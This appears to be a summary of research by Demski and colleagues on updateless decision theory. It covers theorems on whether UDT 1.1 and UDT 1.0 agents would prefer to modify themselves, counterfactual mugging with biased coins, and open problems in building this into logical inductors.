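Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses a policy early has no reason to bind itself to that policy, for example by rewriting its own code. Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's starting beliefs. In their model, some actions change how the agent will respond to later observations. For each policy that includes such actions, there is another that looks the same from outside but involves no self-modification. For example, a robot that would have rewired its circuits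 with a soldering iron can pretend to do so and then behave as if it had.

If expected utility depends only on this outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof relies mainly on this assumption, which excludes problems where the payoff also depends on how the agent reaches its decision, such as the limited predictor problem, where the agent's running time matters.

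UDT 1.0, an earlier version, still uses its starting beliefs but chooses a separate action for each observation, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. It presses red if it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

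Demski and colleagues therefore need further assumptions to prove that UDT 1.0 doesn't prefer to modify itself. In their most realistic theorem, the agent knows what procedure it will use later but not which actions the procedure will recommend. An agent that leaves most of the thinking to its later self is in the same position. But the theorem also assumes that each self-modification can change only one response, and that the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it had already found the best action. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They present all of these results as mathematical sketches.

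The theorems also take the starting beliefs as given, whereas a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues illustrate how they want an agent to handle this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay the $10 if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

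They want an agent to treat the results of its own computations the same way. It would use a result unless doing so affected what happens in the cases where the computation came out differently. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent would ignore the simulated forecast, but it would use its simulation as usual against an opponent that doesn't react. It wouldn't need a fixed f to separate the information it uses from the information it ignores.

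No one has yet built this into a logical inductor. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues call "not a very good one". One obstacle is that the agent's "observation" is now the full list of its current probabilities, and a sentence stating this list is much longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to by then. Sam Eisenstat has proposed rules for assigning probabilities to such long sentences, but they allow an agent to be certain that its probabilities will never change, even though they change every day.
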